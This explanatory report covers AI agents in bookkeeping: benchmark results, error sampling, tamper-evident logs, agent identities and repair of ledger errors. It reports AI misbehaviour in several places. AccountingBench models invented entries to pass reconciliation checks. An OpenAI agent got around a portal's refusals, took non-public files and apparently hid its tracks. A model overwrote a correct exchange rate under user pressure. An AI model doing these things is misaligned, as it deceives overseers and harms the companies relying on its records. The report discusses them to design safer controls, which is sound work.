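| Wrong principle | The agent books the van repair as equipment (error 4) | Both sides are £900 | The garage's job sheet |
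| Offsetting errors | Wages and sales are each £200 too high | Debits and credits are both £200 too high | The payroll report and the sales invoices |

The change to the thief's bank details is harder to classify because it involves no debit or credit, though the payment that follows does. The agent debits supplier 88's account, which records the debt as settled although the supplier has received nothing. This is closest to posting an entry to the wrong account. The bank reconciliation also succeeds, because the bank paid the right amount to the account the company gave it, but the supplier's next statement will still list the invoice as unpaid.

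Accounting software usually rejects one-sided entries, so textbook offsetting errors are now uncommon. The invented bank charge in error 6 similarly offsets the duplicate receipt in the cash account.

AI models seem to make many of their accounting mistakes when choosing the account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested whether 12 models could reproduce the entries that seven real organisations had posted for 118 cryptocurrency transactions. The models received the evidence about each transaction and the organisation's full list of accounts, typically more than 500. They averaged 97.8% on amounts but only 56.3% on choosing the account at the centre of the decision.

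These figures come from the best of three attempts at each task, so a single attempt would probably do worse. On the other hand, the correct answer was whatever the organisation had posted, which might reflect a local habit or even a mistake. Cryptocurrency accounting is also unusually difficult. Still, the models' most common error was to put the right amount in the wrong account, and an entry like that passes both the trial balance and the bank reconciliation.

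### How many entries to sample

Somebody has to compare entries with job sheets, contracts and other documents to find the ones in the wrong account. The company can't afford to do this for all 2,000 entries a day, so it checks a sample.

If a share p of all entries is wrong, an entry picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p. The probability that n such entries are all correct is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

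chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 100 entries has a 39% chance of including at least one error. To raise the chance to 95%, the company must check 598 entries, the smallest n for which 0.995^n is no more than 0.05. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would need to check 2,995.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer misses half of them, the effective p falls to 0.25% and the required sample rises from 598 to 1,197.

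A sample large enough to be likely to catch an error will still miss most of them. The company posts 40,000 entries in a month of 20 working days, and at an error rate of 0.5%, 200 of them are wrong. A sample of 598 will contain about three of those errors, leaving about 197 in the ledger.

The formula multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if every sampled entry has the same chance of being wrong, regardless of the others. A random sample of the whole month's entries comes close enough to meeting this condition. A more convenient sample, such as everything posted on the first Monday, works only if the errors themselves fall at random, and an agent's errors may well not. For example, if a large supplier changes its invoice layout in the third week, the agent could misread all the new invoices in the same way, and the first Monday's sample would contain none of those errors.

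Random sampling is also unlikely to find a rare but expensive error. If one of the month's 40,000 entries replaces a payee's bank details with a thief's, a sample of 598 has a 1.5% chance of including it. That is another reason to approve each change to bank details individually.

### How well AI agents close the books

An AI agent could do the comparing, since it can read documents much faster than a person. APEX-Accounting, a benchmark that Benchek and colleagues published in July 2026, tests this kind of work. It has ten fictional companies, each at the end of a month and each with accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. Accountants wrote 160 tasks, 61 of them reconciliations. The others involved data entry, comparing results with budgets, and preparing schedules of costs that fall in a different period from the payment.

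The agent gets a short request and must find the relevant files itself, seven or eight on average. The grading model then marks its answer against the experts' criteria, about 14 per task. Nine models each attempted every task eight times.

Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average and 59.4% on reconciliations. But it met all the criteria for a task in only 9.5% of attempts. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 2.6% of the tasks (about four) in all eight attempts. On 58% of the tasks, no model ever met all the criteria.

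The agents usually found the right documents and then reasoned badly about them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted donations because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes another common failure, in which a model finds a discrepancy early on but leaves it out of the final journal entry.

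These scores understate how agents would do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues started with 599 tasks, found that leading models did well on them, and kept the companies with the hardest ones. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave simplified versions of the tasks to 12 licensed accountants averaging about five and a half years of experience. The accountants scored about 37%, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

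That comparison is a bit unfair to the accountants, who couldn't ask a colleague for help or draw on experience of the company. The task designers also originally meant the tasks to trip up AI models. Errors compound, so missing one number could ruin the whole score, and the designers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these results that a company is safer with a rushed junior accountant than with a current model, at least on well-defined tasks.

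Newer models also score higher on the full benchmark. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now lists a top score of 71.5%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows that Gemini 4 Argon holds this score, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 about a point behind. The rise from 56.4% is only a rough measure of progress because the test now has 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four attempts instead of three. Mercor says the best models still complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

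### Two zeros and $23,500 in the wrong account

One sample task shows how a successful reconciliation can mislead an agent. A fictional law firm pays some costs for its clients and later recovers the money. It records these payments as an asset in account 1300 of its general ledger and also keeps a separate, detailed ledger of them. The task was to reconcile account 1300 with the detailed ledger and check that the firm had classified its costs correctly.

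Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of $0.00 in both places. It compared several other totals, which also agreed, and found $2,950 of costs mislabeled in the detailed ledger. It concluded that the general ledger needed no adjustment, subject to a review of some records kept elsewhere.

In fact, the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract attorneys as an expense in account 5000, when they belonged in account 1300. This is the opposite of the van repair mistake, because the firm recorded an asset as an expense and so understated its profit. The missing fees affected neither of the two balances, so comparing the balances could not reveal the mistake.

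The model found the attorneys' bills but didn't open the document that allowed the firm to recover the cost. Benchek and colleagues also noted that the model took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting. Its answer met 11 of the 24 criteria but missed the error that the task was about.

The direction of the comparison matters here because account 1300 is empty, so a reconciler who starts there and looks for support will find nothing to question. One who starts with the attorneys' bills and looks up where the firm recorded each one will end up at account 5000.

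### Right entries with the wrong documents

In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage of the work, in which a model turns a pile of documents into entries and then into a balance sheet. They wrote rules for fictional businesses in eight industries and had a program generate invoices, contracts, bank records and irrelevant documents for these businesses. The program also calculated the correct ledger, so they could check every entry exactly. Of the 710 cases in the main test, 230 contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose lines didn't add up to its total. In those cases the model was supposed to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank.

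GPT-5 did best of the six models, producing an exactly correct balance sheet in 46% of the ordinary cases. The others often got the entries right but added them up incorrectly. DeepSeek Chat produced a correct balance sheet in 6.7% of cases, but 47.3% were correct when the researchers' program applied the model's entries to the opening balances. A company could avoid that problem by having conventional software do all the adding.

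The citations would be harder to fix. In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the correct accounts and amount cited the wrong supporting documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points, which suggests that the model had trouble telling similar documents apart. The reviewer relies on these citations during reconciliation, so if the agent attaches the wrong job sheet to an entry, the reviewer may reject a correct entry or, worse, approve a wrong one.

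Tumpati and colleagues then gave three models feedback from the ledger. The program compared the balance sheet each model had submitted with the one its entries implied and reported the differences, for example that current assets were $2,800 too low. The feedback didn't include the right answer. After one chance to revise, the models produced correct balance sheets 30 to 33 percentage points more often.

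But the same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the right contradiction 52 percentage points less often, and Qwen 3 235B 17 points less often. Gemini 3 Flash fell by 13 points, which could have been chance. Tumpati and colleagues think that a list of differences leads a model to make the numbers agree instead of checking whether the documents conflict. The effect may shrink as models improve, because it was mildest in the model that was best at detecting contradictions, and these models are now well behind the best ones, but it would be unwise to assume that it has gone.

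### How models passed the checks in AccountingBench

In 2025, the New York research team Penrose published AccountingBench, which tests whether models can close the books of a real business. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that Penrose built the test from one year of the business's finances. The models had to pass reconciliation checks along the way, and they kept passing them even when they had lost track of the accounts.

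Penrose's explanation survives in a discussion on frontpage, a site that copies the forum Hacker News. The models could pass by inventing transactions, or by using real ones unrelated to the difference, until the totals agreed (error 6). Penrose had explicitly told them not to do this, but said they lost sight of the instruction in their effort to make progress.

The models in that test are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current one would do the same. It is more useful as an example of how a check loses its value. One person in the discussion argued that if a program can test the result cheaply, a company can let the AI keep trying until it passes. That is reasonable when every result that passes is correct, but a bank reconciliation can pass with false records, because countless different false entries would remove a £410 difference.

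Another person in the discussion pointed out that human bookkeepers also often add an entry, known as a plug, just to make the books agree. The bookkeeper at least knows which entry is the plug, and may label it so that someone can look into it later.

### Who should reconcile, and what to reward

An agent shouldn't reconcile its own entries, just as it shouldn't approve them. The reconciler should have read-only access to the ledger and get the statement directly from the bank. Any correction should go to someone else, along with the document that justifies it. Under these rules, the invented company's agent would have needed a bank document to post the £410 charge, and no such document existed.

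The company should also avoid rewarding anyone for a zero difference. If it judges an agent by how many accounts agree at the end of the month, an invented charge scores as well as a real explanation and takes less effort. This applies whether the reward is part of the model's training or a target in its instructions. The agent needs an acceptable way to report that it can't explain a difference. Accountants use a suspense account for this, which temporarily holds amounts that nobody has identified yet. The £410 could stay there, in plain view, until a person found the duplicate receipt.

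It would be better to measure whether the agent finds the right causes of discrepancies. The company could copy FinBalance's method and test the agent on sets of documents with known contradictions. Some of these would have no honest solution, so an agent that made those accounts agree would fail the test.

Matching can still be automated. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, points out that data in a general ledger follow clear rules, such as that debits should equal credits. An ordinary program can check such rules exactly, without inventing anything. It can also match ledger entries to bank statement lines every night, so a duplicate receipt or an unrecorded second payment shows up the next day instead of at the end of the month.

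Suppose such a program pairs 1,900 of the company's 2,000 daily entries. A person who spends three minutes on each of the remaining 100 will need five hours a day, whereas spending one minute on every entry would take more than 33. Some of the paired entries will still be in the wrong accounts, even though their amounts are right.

A language model can help with the remaining 100 if a program checks its suggestions. For example, a customer pays £5,940, but no invoice matches that amount. The model reads the customer's email and suggests that the payment covers invoices of £2,500, £2,000 and £1,500, less a 1% discount. The program can confirm that the three invoices exist, that they are unpaid, and that 99% of £6,000 is £5,940. Someone still has to check that the company agreed to the discount.

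## Immutable logs: what they prove and what they do not

When a reconciliation reveals a £410 receipt in the ledger that never reached the bank, somebody has to find out who or what made the entry, and when. The ledger alone may not be enough, because anyone who can edit an entry may also be able to edit its date and author. An immutable log can help, because nobody can alter it unnoticed.

Calling a log "immutable" slightly overstates its protection. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) accept that nobody can realistically stop the keeper of a digital record from altering or destroying it. They aim instead to guarantee that other people can detect the change.

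### From an append-only table to a hash chain

The simplest log is an append-only table, which allows new rows but not changes or deletions, so the agent can correct a mistake only by adding a compensating entry. This prevents the agent and ordinary staff from altering past entries, but not an administrator who can turn the rule off or edit the files on disk.

A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint is computed from an entry and the previous fingerprint, so it depends on the whole history before it.

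A toy function computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the amount in pounds, and keeping the last three digits. The invented company starts from 000 and posts four entries. Later, an administrator changes the van repair from £900 to £90.

| Entry | Amount | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Office supplies | £1,200 | 200 | 200 |
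| 2. Van repair | £900, later £90 | 300 | 490 |
| 3. Payment to supplier 88 | £3,000 | 100 | 430 |
| 4. Bank fee | £25 | 725 | 035 |

For entry 2, the original sum is 200 × 7 + 900 = 2,300, which gives the fingerprint 300. Changing the amount to £90 makes the sum 1,490 and the fingerprint 490, and the later fingerprints change too. An auditor who wrote down 725 at the end of the day needs only that number to detect that someone altered the history.

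With the toy function, the administrator could hide the change by also raising the bank fee to £715, which brings the last fingerprint back to 725. Nobody knows how to find such an offsetting change with SHA-256. But the administrator could instead recompute every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards and replace the old ones. The log would then be internally consistent, and only someone who still had the original last fingerprint, 725, beyond the administrator's reach could detect the forgery.

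### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses this problem for documents such as laboratory notebooks. In one of its schemes, a time-stamping service links each certificate to the one before, so that even the service can't insert a backdated document. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, later printed a hash in the New York Times every week, so a forger would have had to replace the copies in libraries to change the history unnoticed.

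Checking a chain is slow because, to verify one entry, an auditor has to work through everything between it and a fingerprint the auditor already trusts. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) therefore added trees to the scheme. A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains.

In the toy version, each entry's own fingerprint is the last three digits of its amount. To combine two, multiply the left one by 7, add the right one, and again keep three digits:

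1. Entries 1 and 2 (200 and 900) give 300.
2. Entries 3 and 4 (000 and 025) give 025.
3. Combining 300 and 025 gives a root of 125.

The company gives its auditor the number 125. To prove later that entry 2 is in the log, it sends the auditor the entry and two numbers, 200 and 025. The auditor combines 200 with the entry's 900 to get 300, then combines 300 with 025 to get 125. If the company sent £90 instead, the auditor would get 455 rather than 125.

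Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2^20 is just over a million, a proof for a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compare a 3 KB proof from their tree with an 800 MB proof from a hash chain.

The auditor must also check that today's log extends yesterday's. Otherwise the company could delete an entry from Monday, rebuild the rest of the week's log and lodge a new root. Crosby and Wallach's design lets an auditor demand a short proof that two roots agree on every entry they share. Auditors need to compare their roots with one another's, in case the log's keeper has shown them different histories.

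### A ledger database in current use

Companies can buy databases with these protections built in. Microsoft's *Ledger overview* describes a feature of SQL Server and Azure SQL that puts the rows changed by each transaction into a Merkle tree. The database then groups transactions into blocks, and each block's hash includes the previous block's hash. Append-only tables don't allow updates or deletions, while updatable tables keep the old version of every changed row in a history table. The database can automatically send the latest block's hash, called the digest, to outside storage where it can't be changed.

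An administrator who controls the machine can still edit the database files directly. Recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the stored digests reveals the edit, provided the administrator couldn't change the digests as well. So neither the agent nor the people who run the database should be able to write to the digest store.

Vanhove (2026) writes in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable* that many Microsoft customers set up ledger tables but never run the comparison that verifies them. Without that comparison, the log can't be used to detect tampering. A scheduled job can run it automatically and should ideally report the results to somebody who doesn't run the database.

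### Four claims about one entry

Suppose the agent posts its £410 of invented bank charges (error 6) to a ledger database, and the verification succeeds every night. People could draw four conclusions from this, but the log supports only three of them.

| Claim | Support in the log | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This was written | The entry's hash leads to the lodged root | Very little, if the root is safe and someone runs the check |
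| It was written at this time | The entry existed when the company lodged the root | The exact minute comes from the company's own clock |
| It was written under this identity | The database recorded the login | Someone else may have used the login |
| It is true | None | The bank never made the charge |

As Bayer, Haber and Stornetta explain, showing that a document existed before some moment requires an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe. Lodging the root is such an event. Showing that the document was created after some moment requires it to contain something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices. If the company lodges a root every hour, an entry's place in the log shows roughly when it was added, whatever date the agent gave it.

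A log can't prove the fourth claim because it records whatever it receives. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client could "insert garbage", and they promise only that nobody can later hide or change it undetected. Successful verification may even do some harm if a manager takes "verified" to mean that someone checked the charge against the bank statement.

### Actions that never reach the log

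The log covers only actions taken through tools that write to it. If the agent's payment tool writes to the log but the agent also has the password to the bank's website, it can make a payment there that the log never records. The hashes will still match, and numbering the entries won't help, because a missing number shows that an entry was deleted, and no entry was ever written for this payment.

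In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia, and a government statistics portal kept refusing its requests. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found another way in, retrieved non-public files and, by the agency's account, wrote records to an internal server. A log of requests to the portal's usual entry point would have shown the refusals and perhaps nothing after them. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the agent also appeared to try to hide its tracks, but a bypass can leave a gap in the log even without such an attempt.

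The company can reduce the problem by keeping the bank password inside the logged tool, where the agent can't read it. It can also reconcile the log with outside records. Every payment on the bank statement should have a matching tool call in the log, and a payment without one was made outside the tool.

### What an agent's log should hold

Even a complete list of actions may leave out why the agent took them. Suppose the log shows that the agent changed supplier 88's bank details on 3 March (error 5). By May, someone has emptied the mailbox, and nobody can tell whether the agent followed a thief's email, misread a genuine one or made up the new details, each of which needs a different remedy.

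An ordinary audit trail can leave this out because an investigator can ask the clerk. For an agent, the company has to save the evidence at the time. For the change to supplier 88, a useful log would hold:

| Item | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions | The exact model version, its settings and the text of its instructions | Did the errors begin with an update? |
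| Inputs read | The email with its full sender address, and the old supplier record | What did the agent know, and from whom? |
| Authority | The agent's own login, the task, and the person who gave it permission to change bank details | Was the agent allowed to do this? |
| Actions | Each tool call and the reply | What did the agent change, and did it receive an error? |
| Approval | The approver's name, the exact change approved and what the screen showed | Could the approver have noticed? |

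The log only has to store a hash of each document, and the document can stay in ordinary storage. If the agent reads ten documents for each of its 2,000 daily entries, the hashes take up 640 KB a day. Anyone who later produces an email can show whether it is the one the agent read by comparing its hash with the one in the log.

With these items, an investigator can run the same case again, although the result may differ, as it often did for Bellibatlu and colleagues. If ten repeat runs all followed the thief's email, that would be fair evidence that the email was the cause, but a single run that ignored it would be very weak evidence against that.

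The tools should write the log, not the model. A model that writes its own log entries can leave out a step or record one it never took, as with the missing drug orders in PhysicianBench.

Many agents also explain each decision, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not give the real reason for the entry. An agent could write a plausible reason such as "Supplier notified us of new bank details" whether it had read the supplier's letter, the thief's email or nothing at all. Even when the entry is correct, the model may misreport what it was based on, as the wrong citations in FinBalance showed. An explanation is worth keeping as a lead for an investigator, but the tool's record of which files the agent opened is much better evidence.

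### Agents that work under staff logins

The third claim, about identity, depends on each agent having its own login, which many agents in hospitals lack. Imprivata, which sells login and access software to hospitals, commissioned a survey of 250 US health-care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Brinsa reports that 35% of their organisations run agents in clinical work under identities delegated by clinicians, 46% use both delegated identities and service accounts (logins for software), and 16% use only service accounts.

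If an agent changes a dose under a doctor's login, the log may record the doctor's name, even though the doctor was perhaps treating someone else at the time and has no obvious way to prove it. Using a service account only partly fixes this, because several agents may share one. A better entry would identify both the agent and the doctor, for example "medication agent 12, acting for Dr Shah", and include the task Dr Shah had given the agent.

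The hospital may not know that an agent exists. In the same survey, 72% said that people in their organisation deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) adds that 37% acknowledged giving agents identities and permissions in an ad hoc or unapproved way. Yet according to Pennic's *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (2026), 86% felt confident that they could control what agents do, while only 17% thought that existing identity systems would be enough without adaptation.

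Imprivata benefits from alarming answers, and Brinsa points out that its report gives no response rate, recruitment method or questionnaire. The 72% figure also doesn't mean that 72% of tools lack approval, or that all of those tools are agents. A separate survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026) also found unauthorised AI use, but its figures were lower, with 40% of health-care staff having come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% having used one.

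A valid identity in a log may not belong to the person responsible for an action, as a Canadian case shows. In September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there. Although nobody had forged anything, an access log could have pointed to the physician, who knew nothing about the meeting.

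The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body, has issued guidance calling for every agent to have a unique identity, documented capabilities and defined boundaries, according to a summary by Imprivata (2026).

### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office relied too heavily on a computer record. From 2000, sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract, kept their accounts on a system called Horizon. Every four or five weeks, they counted their cash and stock and compared the count with Horizon's figure. When the count was lower, the Post Office held them responsible for the shortfall, and it prosecuted many of them. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000.

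The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and blamed the shortfalls on carelessness or crime. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) decided the technical questions in a case brought by Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters. The judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which ran the system, could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

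These findings undermined the third and fourth claims. An entry in a branch's accounts might not be the sub-postmaster's, and the accounts might be wrong even if nobody had tampered with them. A hash chain would not have prevented either problem, because it would have preserved a transaction inserted remotely or produced by a bug just as securely as a real sale.

The periodic count was a reconciliation, and in many branches it did reveal a difference between the record and the cash. The Post Office then assumed that the record was right. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, which a sub-postmaster with no access to Fujitsu's systems could rarely do. Fujitsu had a scale of charges for the Post Office's requests for audit data, and the trial touched on whether the charges discouraged the Post Office from asking.

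A public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. According to The Independent, it concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, and found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The inquiry has also examined how the Post Office gathered and presented its evidence, according to *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

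If a hospital lets agents use nurses' logins and a nurse denies having made a chart entry, the log can't show whether the nurse or an agent made it. The nurse should have access to the same evidence as the hospital, including the agent's inputs and tool calls.

### Record-keeping rules

Several laws, most of them written with people in mind, already require logs of this general kind. Under SEC Rule 17a-4, US securities brokers must keep certain electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which they can re-create the original. The trail must identify the individual who changed a record, "if applicable".

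The US Food and Drug Administration's 21 CFR Part 11 applies to electronic records that drug makers and others keep under the agency's regulations. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails, and changes to a record may not obscure earlier entries. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, and nobody else may use it. An agent that signs a manufacturing record with a pharmacist's signature therefore breaks the rule, even if every figure in the record is right.

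The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They would probably cover an agent that decides who qualifies for public benefits, but not one that pays invoices.

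Six months is short for this purpose. If an audit finds the van repair error a year later, a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period will have no record of what the agent read.

### Personal data and the right to erasure

A log that holds everything the agent read will hold a lot of personal data. European and British data protection law gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their data erased, but a company can usually keep an invoice that tax law requires it to keep. The right to erasure conflicts with an immutable log mainly over the extra material the agent read, such as an email in which a supplier's bookkeeper mentions an illness. If the email itself is part of a hash chain, deleting it makes the chain fail its next verification.

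The usual answer is to keep the email elsewhere and log only its hash. The company can then delete the email and the chain still verifies. However, someone can recover short pieces of data from a plain hash by guessing. There are only about 36,500 dates of birth in a century, and a computer can hash them all and find the match in well under a second. The company should therefore add a long random number to the data before hashing it, store the number with the data, and delete both together.

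Another method is to encrypt each person's data under a separate key and put the encrypted version in the log. To erase the data, the company destroys the key. This also makes copies that nobody can track down unreadable. *Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009) addresses the problem of such copies for emails archived by outside providers. The method works only if every copy of the key is destroyed, including those in backups.

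Agents make both methods harder to apply. One email may mention three people, and the agent may have put information from it into a summary or its notes for later tasks. The company needs an index that links each person to the documents and notes that mention them, and the index is itself personal data.

Erasure also destroys evidence. Once the key is gone, an auditor can still use the log to confirm that the agent read a document with a particular hash, but cannot learn from the log what the document contained. The company could keep the inputs for a fixed period, long enough to cover at least one annual audit, and then delete them. Crosby and Wallach's tree supports such a policy because the log's keeper can delete old events under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else.

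## Errors found late: how they spread and how they are repaired

The van repair booked as equipment (error 4) could stay in the ledger until the annual audit. The log would still show what the agent read, but by then the company would have charged months of depreciation on equipment it doesn't own, and might have filed a tax return. The longer an error lasts, the harder it is to undo, because more records come to depend on it.

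### How many errors are in the ledger at once

Each day the agent adds some errors to the ledger, and people find some of the older ones. Once the two rates balance, the number of errors in the ledger is:

errors outstanding = writes per day × error rate × share missed before commit × average detection delay

Here is the calculation with invented figures. The agent makes 2,000 entries a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which is ten. The database rules, the validator and the approver stop half of those before they commit. The other five stay in the ledger for an average of 15 days:

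2,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 × 15 = 75

So on any given day the ledger contains about 75 wrong entries, and nobody knows which ones they are.

Halving any of the four numbers halves the total. A better model might halve the error rate, but if the company then gives the agent twice as much work, the total returns to 75. The detection delay may be the easiest number to change, because the company can run a check more often without waiting for a better model.

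The average delay can mislead, though. Suppose the company finds nine-tenths of the missed errors after five days and the rest after 105 days. The average is still 15 days and the total is still 75, but about 52 of those errors are ones that take 105 days to find. Halving the five-day delay would reduce the total by only about 11. Some errors may never be found. If that were true of one missed error in ten, the ledger would gain a permanent error every two days.

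### How one wrong entry leads to others

The formula counts each error once, but people and programs base new entries on old ones, as with the depreciation on the van repair. An agent unsure how to book the next van repair may look up the last one and book the new one as equipment too.

Suppose each wrong record leads to another every 20 days on average, or 0.05 a day (again an invented figure), and the new ones spread at the same rate. After t days, one error has become e^(0.05 × t) errors, where e is about 2.718. There are then about 2.1 errors after 15 days, 4.5 after 30 and 20 after 60.

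This makes delay more harmful than it appears from the first formula. Five new errors still enter the ledger each day. If each lasts exactly 15 days before the company finds it and repairs everything that came from it, the ledger contains about 112 wrong records instead of 75. If each lasts 30 days, it contains about 348. Doubling the delay roughly triples the number of wrong records, which would only double if errors didn't spread.

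Real errors don't spread this evenly. A misposted repair bill may affect a handful of entries, while a wrong exchange rate affects every foreign invoice until someone corrects it. An error also spreads more slowly once few dependent records are left to affect. A company with limited time for checking should therefore start with the records that many other entries use, such as exchange rates and supplier details, even though few daily entries change them.

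### Documents that agents edit again and again

An agent can also damage a record a little at a time by repeatedly editing the same file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives these edits.

Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. Every edit comes with an instruction for reversing it, so the test needs no answer key. In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. A new session, with no memory of the first, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the result with the original. The researchers ran ten round trips, each starting from the result of the one before.

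After those 20 edits, the three best models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. The figure was only about 5% after the first round trip, so a short trial would have made the models look much more reliable.

About 80% of the loss came from a few bad round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points. Accumulated small slips explain only a minor part. GPT-5.4 had at least one of these large drops in 55% of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. Between these drops, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly.

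Someone who checked the first few edits carefully and then stopped would probably have missed the worst damage. But a program can catch a large failure more easily than a small one. After the ledger task, a program could compare the number of entries and their total amount with the original. It would need both checks because the best models mostly altered content rather than deleting it, and it would still miss an expense moved to the wrong category.

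Models did best with formats that resemble code. In Python, 17 of the 19 models got through all 20 edits with almost no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse with larger documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 60% of those ten times as long.

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models scored about six points lower with the tools than without. The tools made them read more text, and the models often rewrote files by hand when they could have changed them with a program. Better tools might well have helped.

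This test is harsher than most bookkeeping, because an agent that posts invoices through typed operations can't rewrite the rest of the ledger. The results apply better to spreadsheets and text files that agents edit freely. Later models probably do better, since the best GPT score rose from about 15% to 72% between models released 16 months apart.

Newer models can still damage a correct record when someone tells them it is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which a user on a finance team pastes in a line of text claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The company's records list 0.92 as the approved rate for the period, and only an outside feed could show that it had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol had a second agent change the rate, checked that the file contained the new number, and told the user that the file now reflected the live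 figure. At 0.88, a $1,000 invoice converts to €880 instead of €920, and the same error affects every similar invoice after it. The model made damaging corrections like this in about 35% of its runs in the study. A request to correct an entry should therefore go through the same checks as a new entry.

### Restoring a backup or adding a compensating entry

Restoring a backup is the least precise repair because it returns the whole database to an earlier state. If the error is 15 days old, the company has to discard 30,000 entries to remove the wrong one.

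Railway, a company that hosts databases, offers point-in-time recovery, which can return a database to any moment in the archived period. This avoids losing the work done between the last nightly backup and the error, but it still discards all changes made after the error. Restoring one of Railway's ordinary backups removes any newer backups.

Restoring the ledger from a backup makes sense when most of the data are gone. If only a few entries are wrong, it is usually better to load the backup into a separate database, look up the old values there, and correct the live ledger by hand.

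A compensating entry is more precise. It moves the £900 from equipment to repairs and keeps the other entries. But the depreciation also stays in the ledger until someone remembers that it depended on the same mistake.

### Selective repair of five transactions

The most precise method traces what the error has affected and repairs only that. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu describe it in *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002), which deals with malicious changes that have already been committed. A transaction counts as affected if it read a value written by the bad transaction or by another affected one. The system undoes only the bad and affected transactions.

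Suppose the invented company's agent receives a false message about the dollar rate, which should be £0.80. Five transactions follow:

| Transaction | What it read | What it wrote | What it should have written |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1. The agent changes the dollar rate | The false message | £0.75 per dollar | Nothing |
| T2. The agent posts a $1,000 invoice | The rate from T1 | A cost of £750 | A cost of £800 |
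| T3. A colleague records a cash sale | A till receipt | A sale of £300 | A sale of £300 |
| T4. A program updates a £2,000 budget | The cost from T2 | £1,250 left | £1,200 left |
| T5. The agent orders a printer | The budget from T4 | An order for £1,220 | Nothing |

An arrow from each transaction to any that read its result gives the dependency graph:

T1 → T2 → T4 → T5

T3 has no arrows. Restoring a backup from before T1 would remove the errors but also lose the £300 sale. Compensating only for T1 would correct the rate, but the cost would stay at £750, the budget would stay at £1,250, and the department would still have an order it can't afford.

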